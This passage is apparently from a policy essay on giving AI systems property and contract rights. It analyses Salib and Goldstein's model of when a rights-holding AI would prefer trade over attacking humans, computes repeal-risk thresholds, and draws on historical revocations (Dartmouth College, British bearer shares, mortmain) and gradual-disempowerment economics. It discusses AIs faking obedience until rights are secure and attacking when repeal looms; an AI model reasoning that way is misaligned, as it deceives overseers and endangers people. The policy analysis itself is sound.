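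Her proposal combines property rights with the right not to be deleted, which Salib and Goldstein found insufficient by itself. She expects an AI to keep its side of the contract because war would threaten the power grids and chip factories it depends on, and because other AIs would help suppress one that tried to take over. She admits none of this guarantees peace.

Giving an AI inalienable property makes it harder to have the AI pay for damage it causes. Suppose an AI owes a customer $60,000 and owns $90,000 worth of computers. If it needs all of them to keep running, the customer can't collect anything. If it could run on $20,000 worth, a court could sell the rest and pay the customer in full. Many legal systems similarly let human debtors keep basic possessions. But somebody would have to decide how much computing power an AI needs, and an AI that had made a hundred copies of itself could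 claim that it needed a hundred times as much. Sekatskaya leaves how to count copies to public debate.

She would extend rights gradually, as each side showed that the other could trust it. But by her own account, AIs fake obedience when they are under threat. An AI that knew its rights would become permanent after ten years of good behaviour would have a reason to behave well for those ten years, whatever it planned to do afterwards. The state would then discover those plans only after it had lost the power to take the rights back.

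### How much fear of repeal the peace can survive

A cautious legislature would want to be able to repeal any grant of rights to AIs, because nobody knows how it would turn out. But the grant reduces the danger only if the AI believes humans won't repeal it. Salib and Goldstein's payoffs allow a rough estimate of how confident the AI must be. The illustrative calculation below uses their numbers but isn't from their article.

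Suppose first that the AI thinks humans might attack straight away. If humans keep their word, it expects to make 2,000 trades, worth 6,000. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that humans will attack, trading is worth half of 6,000, or 3,000. Attacking is worth half of 5,000 plus half of 1,000, also 3,000. So the AI would attack if it thought the chance was higher than 50%. If it expected only 1,667 trades, worth 5,001, a chance of about one in a thousand would be enough to make it attack.

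It is more realistic to assume that the risk of repeal persists. Suppose the AI gains 3 from each trade, keeps what it has already earned, and gets nothing more once humans repeal its rights. If the chance of repeal after each trade is *h*, the AI can expect to make 1/*h* trades, worth 3/*h* in total. An attack on unsuspecting humans is worth 5,000 to the AI, so it prefers to attack if 3/*h* is less than 5,000, or *h* is more than 0.06% (about one in 1,667).

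The yearly risk this amounts to depends on how often the AI trades. The last column of the table assumes that humans would pay the AI 4,000 in compensation if they repealed its rights, which raises the limit to 0.3% per trade.

| Trades | Yearly chance of repeal above which attack pays | The same with compensation of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| One a week | 3% | 14% |
| One a day | 20% | 67% |
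| Ten a day | 89% | over 99% |

Nobody knows what an attack or a trade would be worth, so the percentages aren't forecasts. If each trade were worth 30 instead of 3, the limit per trade would be ten times higher. But the peace is clearly weakest when the grant is new and there is little trade, which is also when legislators would most want to be able to change their minds.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than immediate ones. They write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the AI is patient enough. Discounting reduces the total in the same way as a risk of repeal, so if each trade were worth over 0.06% less to the AI than the one before, even an endless series would be worth less than 5,000.

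An expiry date like the one in Delaware's draft would be especially bad. An AI that traded once a day for three years would gain about 3,285 in total, so it would prefer to attack from the start. The AIC doesn't create this problem, because its agent owns nothing and has no rights to lose when the act expires, but that also means the AIC gives the agent no reason to keep the peace.

A long notice period has the same weakness. Ten years' warning of a repeal would help landlords and suppliers adjust. But an AI that traded daily would prefer to attack once it had fewer than 1,667 trades left, about four and a half years before the repeal took effect, if not sooner.

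Taking property from individual AIs that break the law is much easier to reconcile with peace than withdrawing economic rights from all AIs. If an AI could lose its property only when a court found that it had broken the law, an AI that trusted the courts could protect its property by obeying the law. A general repeal would take property even from AIs that had done nothing wrong, so obeying the law wouldn't protect them.

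A legislature could also stop granting rights to new AIs and let existing ones keep theirs. Existing AIs would then have little reason to fight, but they might never die, and if their copies counted as the same AI, the change would have little effect. Compensation is more promising, but AIs would have to believe that a legislature willing to repeal their rights would still pay them, which might depend on whether a constitution protected their property.

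### AIs that no longer need to trade

If AIs became better than people at everything, they might have no reason to buy human work. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs could still gain by leaving less valuable tasks to people and spending their own time on more valuable ones. That would not guarantee that people could earn a living. AIs might also want to buy land or computers that people own, but only until they had bought them. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour had no value by that point, "AI rights for human safety would fail".

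In a footnote they mention a way to delay this. People could set up a system that, if the AIs seized power, would automatically destroy resources the AIs wanted. The AIs would then gain less from an attack, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

Problems could arise long before AIs stopped needing people. If people expected AIs to stop needing them in twenty years, they would have a reason to withdraw the rights while they still could, and the AIs would know this. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from continuing, but that is convincing only if neither side expects the gains to end. Assadi's argument would still apply after people had nothing to sell, but any protection it offered them would then have to work without trade.

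### Giving resources to a hostile AI

An AI that can earn money can also buy computers and weapons, and hire people. Salib and Goldstein take this risk seriously but think economic rights would still reduce the danger overall, because an AI would have no reason to use its wealth to attack as long as it gained more from trade than from war.

They add that rights would make it possible to regulate AIs directly. An AI that profits from obeying the law has something to lose by breaking it, so the law could forbid AIs to buy weapons or improve their own minds. This addresses the earlier problem that punishment can't deter an AI that expects to be deleted anyway. Deterrence works best for small offences, because an AI that expected to win a war wouldn't expect to be punished for starting it.

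In the model, an attack is also worth 5,000 however rich the AI becomes. If the AI spent its earnings on becoming stronger, that value would rise. Suppose each trade earned the AI 3 and also added 3 to the value of an attack. After 1,667 trades, the AI would have gained 5,001, but an attack would be worth 10,001. A ban on weapons might prevent some of this, but computing power is useful for both ordinary work and fighting, so a government would need to limit how much of it an AI could own, or at least know how much it had.

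The model also treats all AIs as a single player. If 999 out of a thousand AIs preferred trade, the last one might still attack. Sekatskaya expects the others to help stop it, which seems plausible if they are about as strong and have property of their own to protect. Salib and Goldstein think there might be only one important AI at first, in which case no others could help.

### Whether humans would keep their word

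Salib and Goldstein answer doubts that humans would keep their promise mainly by arguing that people would gain from keeping it. A right not to be deleted burdens people every day, whereas a contract makes both sides better off. They also argue that law has some force even when people could break it, because millions of people use it to predict what others will do, and changing it takes time and wide agreement.

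But the temptation to attack would grow with the AI's wealth, so the more successful the arrangement was, the more money a government could raise by ending it. If an AI traded once a day for ten years and saved everything, it would have 10,950. If people could take this as well as the usual 5,000 by attacking, they would gain 15,950, which would take more than fourteen years of further daily trade to earn.

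Humans would have conflicting interests in whether AIs kept their economic rights, so they can't be treated as a single player. People who bought vaccines or cheap software from AIs would lose if a legislature repealed those rights, but workers who had lost their jobs to AIs might gain, as might the companies that had once owned the AIs. A party could win an election by promising repeal even if repeal would make the country poorer as a whole. An AI would have to keep judging the chance of repeal for as long as it wanted to trade, and even a bill that never left committee might make it doubt that its rights would last.

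Salib and Goldstein say that the rights are "not a panacea" and that a catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways. They also say that banning dangerous AIs until developers know how to make them safe might be wise, if it were feasible. They doubt that it is, so their proposal is for a world in which such AIs exist anyway.

While AIs are too weak to win a fight, a government can keep the power to revoke the rights it grants them without making an attack more likely. It would have to give up that power, or ensure that using it would seriously harm the government, before AIs became strong enough to resist. By then, AIs could look at how the government had treated earlier grants. Even if it had revoked them for good reasons, later AIs might conclude that it would revoke theirs too.

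## How legal capacities have been taken back before: company charters, bearer shares and land held by the church

Governments have taken back legal capacities before, though never from software. American states gained the power to rewrite company charters after the Supreme Court had ruled that charters were binding contracts. The United Kingdom abolished bearer shares, which belonged to whoever held the paper certificate. English kings tried for two and a half centuries to limit the church's landholdings, and then Henry VIII took much of the land. In all three cases people had come to rely on the law, and how much they lost depended a good deal on what the government had prepared.

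### Dartmouth College and the power to repeal

The British Crown chartered Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, in 1769 and put trustees in charge. In 1815 the trustees removed the college's president, John Wheelock. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) recounts how the state legislature then amended the charter to create a new board, which reinstated Wheelock. The college split into two camps, each with its own professors and students. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the treasurer, who had sided with the new board and kept the college's seal and record books.

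The old trustees won in February 1819. The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* that the college's royal charter was such a contract and that the Revolution had not dissolved it. New Hampshire therefore couldn't change the charter in any important way without the corporation's consent. Chief Justice John Marshall's argument was largely about reliance, since donors had given the college property on the understanding that its trustees would manage it in perpetuity (*Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)*, encyclopedia entry).

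If the law had stayed there, a state that let AI agents run companies could never have changed its mind about the companies it had already created. But Cotter, in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819)*, points to a separate opinion by Justice Joseph Story, who wrote that a legislature could reserve the right to amend a charter when it granted one. Over the following decades most states put such a reservation into their constitutions or general company laws. Delaware's LLC statute, for instance, allows the legislature to alter or repeal any of its provisions and makes the rights of members and managers subject to that power. (Delaware's draft law on AI companies would also expire unless legislators renewed it.)

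A state couldn't add the reservation later to a charter that lacked one. In the early 1870s the Supreme Court held North Carolina to a tax exemption it had given a railroad in the 1830s. A state could therefore withdraw a capacity from existing companies without their consent only if the law had reserved that power before they formed. The law generally does this for LLCs, which makes the company route easier to reverse on this point than a new status that a legislature grants without thinking about repeal.

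### What a repeal leaves standing

In *Greenwood v. Freight Company*, a case from the early 1880s, the Supreme Court considered what a state can end by repealing a company's charter. Massachusetts had repealed the charter of a company that ran freight tracks through the streets of Boston, and had created a rival that could take over the tracks if it paid for them. A shareholder in the old company sued and lost. Because the state had reserved the power to repeal the charter, it could end the company's existence and its right to use the streets. But the company's land, equipment and contractual claims remained available to its creditors and shareholders.

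Suppose Virginia decides in 2040 that every LLC must have a human member, and orders those without one to wind up. Ines's old company has a $400,000 warehouse and $50,000 worth of kettles, and it owes a bank $150,000. The bank would still be entitled to its money. The remaining $300,000 would normally go to the company's owners, but this company has none, so Virginia could pass a law claiming the money, much as states claim the estates of people who die without heirs.

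Two parts of the Constitution limit how a state can do this. The Contract Clause, on which Dartmouth relied, also protects the company's contracts with outsiders, such as the bank loan. The clause is weaker than it was in 1819. In 1934 the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that gave struggling homeowners more time to pay their mortgages. Under the test in *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), a judge asks whether the law substantially impairs a contract and, if it does, whether it is a reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose. A repeal would probably pass if it let existing leases and loans run to the end of their terms, but might not if it cancelled them overnight. The clause doesn't apply to Congress.

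The Takings Clause requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. If Virginia seized a warehouse from a company with human owners, it would have to pay for the warehouse, but it probably wouldn't have to pay the owners for the loss of the company's legal form. When the government's action falls short of seizure, courts weigh the size of the loss, investors' reasonable expectations, and the character of the action. Investors have had fair warning if the statute governing their company reserves the state's power to repeal it.

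Under the clause, a memberless LLC could presumably claim compensation for the $300,000 before it finished winding up, because an LLC can own property. But the compensation would join the same surplus, which nobody is entitled to, and the state could claim that too. Withdrawing ownerless companies therefore costs a legislature less than withdrawing ordinary ones.

Neither clause offers much protection to people who depend on the company but have no contract or property at stake. A café that expected to keep buying Ines's kettles at cost would have to find another supplier.

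### Rights that no charter gave

A legislature can use a reserved power to take back what company law gave, but not rights that come from the Constitution. The Supreme Court has recognized several constitutional rights for companies since the Dartmouth College case.

Histories of companies' constitutional rights in the United States usually start with *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a dispute over taxes on railway fences. The Supreme Court decided it on a narrow point about the fences. But the court's reporter printed above the opinion a remark by the chief justice that all the justices thought the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection applied to corporations. Later courts treated the remark as law. Companies later won rights to due process and, in 1906, some protection from unreasonable searches, although the court refused them the right against self-incrimination.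 In 1978 the court ruled in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* that companies could spend money on ballot questions. *Citizens United* (2010) extended this to independent spending for and against candidates.

A later constitutional right can undo an old restriction, as happened in Montana. The state banned corporate election spending in 1912, after years of domination by its copper magnates, and the US Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2012, relying on *Citizens United* (Thomas, 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues*).

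Hawaii and Montana are now trying to get round *Citizens United* by withdrawing a legal capacity. Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, devised the strategy, which is to shorten the list of powers that state law gives to corporations (Moore, 2025, *Transparent Election Initiative*). Supporters of a similar bill told the Minnesota House of Representatives that the Supreme Court had often considered whether companies have a right to spend on politics, but never whether a state must give them the power to do so.

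Hawaii's governor signed its law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. Montana's voters approved Initiative 194 on 3 November by roughly 65% to 35%. From 1 January 2027, the initiative will remove the power to spend on elections from companies, nonprofits and trade associations, including those from other states that do business in Montana. According to Skadden's *Michigan And Montana Voters Approve Ballot Measures Further Restricting Corporate Political Spending* (2026), an entity that breaks the rule forfeits its privileges under Montana law, such as limited liability and perpetual duration. To get them back, it must disgorge everything it spent and certify that it will comply in future.

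This is general withdrawal of a single capacity, with less than two months between the vote and the effective date. An earlier draft, a constitutional amendment, would have revoked every power Montana had ever given to an "artificial person" and then granted back the ones the drafters wanted to keep, according to the text quoted in the state supreme court's *Opinion and Order* (2026). A transitional clause, which Occupy SF's *Montana constitutional initiative on corporate personhood* reproduces, would have protected existing contracts and debts. A legislature could use the same design for AI-run companies, revoking their powers on a fixed date, granting them again to companies with a human in charge, and leaving existing debts alone.

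The Montana version's survival is doubtful. The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026) reports that opponents, including the state Republican committee, sued on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. The law firm Holtzman Vogel's *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending* argues that *Citizens United* rules out restrictions based on a speaker's "corporate identity", however a state words them. Montana's attorney general won't defend the measure, and the office of Hawaii's attorney general opposed that state's bill before it passed, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Gov. Green signs law that targets corporate influence in politics* (2026). Wing's *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (2026), a page by a group that supports Hawaii's law, reports that two lawsuits over the law were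 awaiting rulings in mid-November.

The opponents have the stronger case under existing precedent, because courts are wary of letting a state require someone to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit it could have withheld. In 1922, for example, the Supreme Court held that Arkansas couldn't cancel an out-of-state company's licence because the company had taken a case to federal court. But Daniel Greenwood, a law professor at Hofstra University, told Bloomberg Government (*Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United*) that nobody he knows understands where the line is.

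A defeat for Montana would not stop a state from withdrawing the capacity to own a warehouse, since that isn't speech. But it would let AI-run companies spend money to elect legislators who opposed repeal. The penalty for breaking the rule, losing limited liability, would also have no effect on a memberless LLC like Ines's, because it has no owner who could become liable for its debts.

### Whether an AI-run company would inherit these rights

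A company with human shareholders would almost certainly keep its constitutional rights if it put an AI agent in charge. The same people would own the shares and have the same money at stake, and none of the decisions above depended on who managed the company day to day.

A company with no people in it is a harder case, because the Supreme Court has justified companies' rights in different ways. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), which concerned a statute on religious freedom, the court said that corporations are given rights to protect the people connected with them, such as shareholders and employees. On that reasoning, a memberless LLC with no staff has nobody to protect. In *Bellotti*, the court relied instead on the public's interest in hearing what companies have to say, and the majority thought the value of speech didn't depend on its source, an argument that applies about as well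 to software.

So an ownerless company might have a better claim to buy political advertisements than to keep its surplus. No court has decided either question. A legislature can't settle them by statute, but it can keep them from arising by requiring every company to have human owners. That would be much harder after a court had ruled that an ownerless company had constitutional rights of its own.

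### Bearer shares

Until 2015 a British company could issue a certificate, called a share warrant, that made whoever held it the owner of the shares. The holder could sell them by handing over the paper. The company typically paid dividends in exchange for coupons, and its register recorded the warrant without naming an owner (Falk, 2022, judgment in *In the Matter of Waterside Nursery Limited*). This anonymity suited both honest investors who wanted privacy and people hiding money. In June 2013 the G8 countries, meeting at Lough Erne in Northern Ireland, promised to make company ownership more transparent.

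The government had a law ready within two years. Section 84 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* (2015) banned new warrants, and a schedule to the act dealt with the old ones. Holders had nine months to exchange them for ordinary shares registered in their own names. The timetable was:

- 26 May 2015: the ban on new warrants took effect.
- Late June 2015: companies had to have told holders about the exchange and what would happen if they ignored it.
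- Late December 2015: holders who hadn't exchanged could no longer sell, vote or receive dividends. The company had to put their dividends in a separate bank account.
- Late January 2016: companies had to have sent a second notice.
- 26 February 2016: the right to exchange ended.
- Late May 2016: companies had to have asked a court to cancel any warrants that were left.

If the holder had received the notices, the court had to cancel the warrant and the shares. The company then paid the court the shares' face value, any premium investors had originally paid on top, and the dividends it had held back. The former holder could claim this money only within three years and only in "exceptional circumstances", which might include a serious illness.

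A warrant holder who missed the deadline could lose almost the full value of their shares. Suppose a company worth £500,000 had issued 1,000 shares at their face value of £1, and somebody held a warrant for 100 of them, worth £50,000. If the holder missed the deadline, the company would pay £100 into court, plus any withheld dividends, and the other £49,900 would in effect go to the remaining shareholders. Mrs Justice Falk described cancellation as effective expropriation. Company Law Club's *Newsletter 2015 Issue 01* (2015) called the rules "quite harsh".

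A holder who hadn't received the notices got a further two months. Falk's case concerned Waterside Nursery, which owned the land under a plant nursery. Since 2000, a trustee in Guernsey had kept the warrant for all 1,000 of the company's shares for James Finlayson, its only director. The company had mistakenly reported the trustee to the authorities as a registered shareholder, so nobody pursued the trustee in 2015. Finlayson found out only in 2021, when he took advice about transferring the shares, and by then he couldn't transfer them or vote with them.

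Falk ruled that a court could still act five years after the deadline, because otherwise the shares could never be used or cancelled. The trustee would have two months to exchange the warrant. If it failed to, the court's order would cancel every share in the company and leave it without an owner, roughly the position in which Ines's LLC began.

Nobody received compensation for losing anonymity, but holders who came forward kept the same investment under their own names, so most had little to complain about. The small number of British companies with bearer shares also helped. Both holders and company officers had reason to comply, because holders would lose money if they did nothing and officers committed an offence if they failed to send the notices or go to court. British companies must have at least one human director, so there was normally somebody to prosecute.

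### Land in the dead hand

English kings faced a more direct version of the problem that AI owners would create. In the thirteenth century most landholders held their land from a lord, and the lord earned money when one of them died. The heir paid a fee to take over. If the heir was a child, the lord could take the income from the land until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, the lord got the land back. A monastery never died and never had a child heir. Once a landholder gave it a field, the lord lost those payments for good. Lawyers called this mortmain, from the French for "dead hand". (How wealth accumulates with an owner that never dies is a separate question from the lords' lost fees.)

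Edward I's Statute of Mortmain, in 1279, prohibited further transfers of land to religious houses but let them keep what they already had. It left enforcement to people who would profit from it. If a monastery acquired a field anyway, the lord directly above could seize it within a year. If he did nothing, the next lord up had six months, and so on up to the king.

They soon found ways to acquire more. A monastery would sue a friendly landowner, claiming it had always owned the field, and the landowner would let it win. Parliament responded in 1285 by requiring a jury to check who had the better title. Donors also gave land to trusted individuals, who held it for the monks' benefit. The legal owner was then a mortal man, much like the cousin Ines might name as manager to get round Ohio's ban. Parliament closed this gap only in 1391. It gave those involved until the following Michaelmas to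 get a royal licence or dispose of the land, and extended the rules to guilds and towns, which, like monasteries, did not die.

The licences weakened the statute more than the tricks did. The king could exempt a gift from the ban, usually for a fee, after a local inquiry into what he and others would lose by it. Over the fourteenth century this became routine. In effect, the church paid to acquire more land, and the Crown had an income that depended on it continuing to do so.

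Henry VIII eventually broke up the largest holdings. His officials surveyed the church's income in 1535, and an act of 1536 closed monasteries with incomes below £200 a year. The larger ones surrendered one by one. Their abbots and monks signed deeds giving the king everything, and a second act in 1539 confirmed his title. The last abbey, Waltham, surrendered in March 1540, 261 years after Edward's statute. About 800 religious houses had closed in four years.

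Compensation depended on how much trouble a person could cause. Abbots who cooperated received generous pensions, ordinary monks often got about £5 a year, and most friars got nothing. A new government department, the Court of Augmentations, dealt with pensions and debts. Tenants generally kept their leases and paid rent to a new landlord. Servants who lost their jobs, and poor people who had lived partly on the monks' charity, had little to claim. Anger at the closures helped start a large rebellion in the north of England in 1536. Henry VIII executed its leaders and, in 1539, the abbots of Glastonbury, Reading and Colchester.

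The Crown sold most of the land within a couple of decades, which made the confiscation irreversible. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, landowners in Parliament refused to accept the pope's authority again until his envoy agreed that they could keep the land they had bought.

Those landowners sat in the Parliaments that approved the closures, and many then bought the monasteries' land, evidently confident that the king would not take their own. Like the American settlers, they are a counterexample to Guive Assadi's argument that owners protect one another's property because they fear theirs will be taken next.

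### Owners that somebody could compel

The British timetable would work well for ending the A-corp, the company form in which AIs manage and identifiable humans own. A legislature could give owners nine months to convert their A-corps into ordinary companies with human directors, suspend their dividends after seven months, and prosecute those who ignored the notices. Owners would keep their investment, and landlords and customers would hardly notice.

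A memberless company has nobody to put that pressure on. There is no director to prosecute, and no shareholder who will hurry to register before the dividends stop. The legislature could suspend the company's power to trade instead, but its customers and staff would suffer first. The earlier owners all were people or acted through people. Henry needed abbots to sign the deeds, and he could offer them a pension or have them hanged. Dartmouth's trustees could sue a treasurer over a seal and account books, and Finlayson could instruct a lawyer.

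An AI agent might respond to threats and offers too, if it needs the company to pursue its goals. But a notice period that helps human owners adjust also gives software time to move its money. To prevent this, Britain made late transfers of share warrants void, which worked because a share is worth something only if the company honours it. Whoever has a cryptocurrency key controls the asset, as with a bearer share, but ether has no issuer to refuse the new holder, so declaring a late transfer void wouldn't bring the money back.

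Land and bank deposits are much easier to recover. Henry VIII's surveyors knew where the church's fields were, and land can't be moved. A court today can transfer a warehouse by changing the land register, and empty an account by ordering the bank to pay, without the company's cooperation. So a legislature could recover most of what an ownerless company had, if the company kept its wealth in things that only legal persons can hold.

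Whether a state withdraws a legal capacity also depends on what it stands to gain. Henry's predecessors had earned fees by licensing the monasteries' growth, whereas Henry stood to gain a fortune by closing them, and only he did so. A state that collects annual fees and taxes from AI-run companies is in the same position as his predecessors. If the companies were rich and had no owners, the state would instead have an incentive to withdraw their legal capacities, because it could claim a surplus that belonged to no voter. That would make withdrawal politically easier, but Salib and Goldstein fear that the same temptation would lead an AI to strike first, which the monasteries had no means of doing.

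Lawmakers have reason to act early, while few companies would be affected. Britain could be harsh about bearer shares because few companies had them. The reserved power protected a state only against companies formed after the state adopted it, and a requirement to name a responsible human has the same limitation. Bayern, who generally has few worries about flexible company forms, suggests that public records could track the humans nominated to answer for a company, and that lawmakers could reconsider what those people are liable for. Congress moved in that direction in 2021 by requiring many companies to report their human owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

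If AI-run companies had to name such a person when they formed, and replace anyone who died or left, a later legislature would have someone to notify. If the legislature imposed this requirement only at the time of repeal, companies that still had an owner would comply, but those without one would have to find a volunteer, or the courts would have to pursue their assets.

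## What AI ownership would mean for people's place in the economy

Like a monastery, a company with no owner could keep accumulating property for centuries because it would have no natural lifespan. With an AI agent in charge, it might also need no staff. If such companies did much of an economy's business, people would have less bargaining power as workers, owners and customers. A legislature that wanted to revoke the companies' legal capacity would then be acting for voters on whom the economy no longer depended.

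### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they can't run without them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. (These figures overlap because the first measures income and the second measures spending.) A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all want to earn a living, and she has the money because she works too.

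Governments also depend on people, who pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or a similar resource, depend less on their citizens because they don't have to tax them much and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

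Advanced AI could do the work, generate the tax revenue and police the streets. Elections and consumer boycotts would still exist, but a government or company would lose less by ignoring them. People could lose influence this way without any AI plotting it, because firms that kept people in charge would lose customers to faster rivals, and countries would fear falling behind one another. Students would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would give employers even more reason to use machines.

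Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people get richer but their share of income and influence shrinks, and more of the economy serves purposes that mean nothing to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks prosperous.

Rentier states are imperfect evidence for this. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while earning a great deal from oil since the 1970s. This suggests that institutions citizens won while they had leverage may outlast the leverage. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so the example can't show how long those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed citizens' work or taxes.

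*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Voters might interrupt that progress, because people who had lost their jobs would still outnumber the owners of the machines and could elect a government that taxed or slowed automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to discourage this, because a country that held back would worry about the ones that didn't.

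### Lost jobs and missing owners

Automation lowers the demand for human labour whoever owns the machines, while AI ownership determines who gets the income the machines produce. Discussions of AI-run companies often treat these two effects as one, although a law can change one without changing the other.

Suppose the same AI agent runs two kettle shops, each with no employees and a profit of $100,000 a year. Ines owns one, and a memberless LLC owns the other. Both shops have put the same number of shop assistants out of work, so banning memberless companies wouldn't bring back any jobs.

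The two shops differ in what happens to the $100,000 profit. Ines can spend hers on a holiday, leave it to her children or lose it in a divorce, and other businesses compete to please her when she spends it. The memberless shop's profit stays in the company, where the agent might use it to buy stock, servers or another shop, so a business that wants some of that money has to please the agent. Even if Ines reinvested all her profit, she would own the larger shop and could change her mind the following year.

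So for people's income, whether a human has the residual claim matters much more than whether a human manages the company. A human has that claim in Ines's shop, and also in Delaware's draft AI company, as long as there is a person somewhere behind the member entitled to its profits. No human would have a residual claim on property that an AI owned in its own right. A memberless company whose founder told it to give its profits to mathematicians is a mixed case, since people receive the money but nobody can demand more of it or close the company and take the rest.

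Keeping residual claims in human hands doesn't guarantee that many people will hold them. If ten people owned every automated company, all the income would belong to humans, but almost everybody else would be about as badly off as if software owned the companies. Ownership doesn't guarantee power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position.

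### What people could earn alongside cheap AI

Suppose an AI costs $0.50 an hour and can answer ten customer emails in that time, or $0.05 per email. A person who can answer one email an hour can then earn at most $0.05 an hour, because an employer would use the AI rather than pay more. That comes to $100 over a working year of 2,000 hours.

Both sides still gain from trade. If the employer pays a person $0.04 an email, ten emails cost $0.40 instead of $0.50, and the AI has an hour free for something else. The person earns $0.40 that she wouldn't otherwise have had. Economists call this comparative advantage. A producer who is better at everything can still gain from trading with someone who is worse, because the better producer's time has other uses. The principle guarantees that both sides gain, but it sets no minimum, and here the person earns 40 cents for ten hours of work.

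The limit rises with the price of AI time. If high demand raised the price of an hour of the AI's time to $50, the same person could earn up to $5 an hour. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare people to ants, which might still have something to offer a much more capable species whose time is valuable.

*We Won't be Missed* (2025) presents a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Restrepo assumes that computers can do every kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power, that the supply of computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy or food is bottleneck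 work, while supplementary work might include hospitality and the arts.

In the long run, computers do at least part of all the bottleneck work. People may have some supplementary work to themselves, but only because it pays too little to justify using a computer. No wage can exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

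where *Q* is the computing power of all machines, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work, and *A* is what one unit of computing power produces. Labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). As *Q* grows and *H* doesn't, the share falls towards zero.

Restrepo illustrates this with estimates of computing power. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, all of today's computers together about 10²¹, and those of the distant future up to 10⁵⁴. Even at the highest figure for the brain, eight billion people would earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of that future economy's income. But today the world's brains still have at least 80,000 times the computing power of its computers. So labour's share would collapse only after an enormous expansion of computing, unless AI can do people's work with far less computing power than a brain uses, as it may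 for many office tasks. In their published response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) likewise say the predictions are about a world with abundant computing.

Restrepo also finds that total wages would never fall below their level before advanced AI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so if they choose not to, they must be earning at least as much outside it. The $0.05 wage can be consistent with this. It still buys one answered email, as an hour's pay always did, and it buys as much bread and clothing as before if AI has made them cheaper to the same degree.

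The argument fails for things AI can't make more of. The zone would need land and energy, and would have to pay as much for them as AI companies would. Restrepo replies in a footnote that people's income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise in total, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That assumption would no longer hold under AI ownership. If memberless companies bought the land around Ines's town, the higher rents would go to them, and her neighbours would pay more for housing out of the same wages.

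The result also applies only to workers as a group. Restrepo expects automation to be gradual if computing power is scarce. But if computing power is plentiful and only know-how is missing, he expects wages for a skill to drop suddenly when computers learn the last task that required that skill.

Anton Korinek, another economist who works on advanced AI, is less reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues report that he and Joseph Stiglitz considered in 2018 whether rapidly multiplying AIs could make basic necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend their property. Kulveit and colleagues also adapt a simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which assumes that the share of tasks left to people falls to zero within a fixed time. In the simulation, wages rise at first, then collapse before computers can do everything. If that is right, a government that saw good wage growth in the early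 years of automation could infer very little about what would come next.

### How fast ownerless wealth could grow

If wages fell, it would matter more who owns the world's wealth. In a simple example, entities that no person owns, directly or indirectly, hold 1% of that wealth and reinvest everything they earn. People hold the other 99%, reinvest 60% of what it earns and spend the rest. Both earn the same return, *r*, compounded continuously. The entities' wealth then grows at *r* a year and people's wealth at 0.6*r*, so the two become equal after ln(99)/(0.4*r*) years. That is about 115 years if the return is 10% and 38 years if it is 30%.

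| Yearly return | Ownerless share reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 years | 230 years | 340 years |
| 10% | 60 years | 115 years | 170 years |
| 30% | 20 years | 38 years | 57 years |

This calculation isn't a forecast. One per cent of the world's wealth is several trillion dollars, so even the starting point is a long way off, and a steady 30% return would require AI to speed up economic growth enormously. The calculation also leaves out several things that would slow ownerless entities down: taxes, government payments, bankruptcies, lost lawsuits, and wages, which people can save and invest.

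New grants would speed them up. If people gave or bequeathed 0.1% of their wealth to ownerless entities each year, the two halves would be equal after about 83 years instead of 115, at a 10% return. Bayern expects some founders to want a service to run at cost, and they would be making grants of this kind.

People wouldn't be poor when software's share of wealth came to equal theirs, because their own wealth would have grown nearly a thousandfold by then, whether the return was 10% or 30%. This is relative disempowerment, and some people might happily accept it. But the amount of land would be the same, and software would have half the money to bid for it.

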